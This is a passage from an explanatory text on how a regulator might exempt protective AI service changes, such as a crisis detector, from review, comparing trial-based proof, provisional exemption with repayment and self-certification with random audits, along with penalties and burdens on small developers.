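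Repayment also depends on an uncertain estimate. The earlier trial of a million users per group could not distinguish a $6 million loss from a $23 million gain. With a result like that, the company pays nothing if the regulator has to prove that the gain was above the margin, but if the company has to prove that it was below, the company pays, perhaps for a gain it never had. It seems fairer to put the burden of proof on the company, which designs the trial and chose to ask for the exemption, provided that it can use the more precise comparison of affected users.

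Self-certification is faster still. The company signs a statement that the change is protective, keeps its records and releases the change to everyone. The regulator then audits a random sample. In the example of 100 filings that include 20 disguised upgrades, a regulator that audits 20% of filings and exposes half of the false claims it audits would catch only two upgrades on average. The procedure works only if the penalty deters companies from filing most of the 20.

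| Procedure | Crisis cases with old replies over three months | Room for abuse | Burden on a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 300,000 | No exemption to abuse | The usual filing |
| Proof before exemption | 290,000 | Small, apart from gains that the trial misses | A trial it may have too few users to run |
| Provisional exemption with repayment | 10,000 | The company keeps any head start, and may dispute the estimate | The same trial, and possibly a bill after it has spent the money |
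| Self-certification with random audits | None | Large unless audits are frequent or penalties are high | Record-keeping, and an occasional audit |

The two procedures that need a trial would be hardest on small developers. Suppose a chat service has 100,000 users, who pay in the same pattern as the example assistant's users and bring in $1.2 million a year. A trial that split all of them into two equal groups could rule out only gains above about 9%. A margin of 0.1% would be $1,200 a year, less than the cost of checking. The regulator could set a minimum margin in dollars, perhaps $200,000 a year, so that such a company could qualify without measuring trivial amounts.

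Penalties also need adjusting for company size. A fixed penalty of $120 million deters a startup with only $5 million to lose no more than a $5 million penalty would. If the chance of detection is 10%, a penalty of ten times the gain would be proportionate for both large and small companies. But a startup that expects to fail may still take the risk, so the regulator might audit such companies more often.

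The choice also depends on what the regulator can undo. Self-certification suits a login patch, which has little room for a hidden upgrade. A provisional exemption suits the crisis detector, because the company can withdraw the detector later and most people in crisis benefit in the meantime. An exemption from a cap on computing power calls for proof first, because the company can't give back what it learned from a training run.
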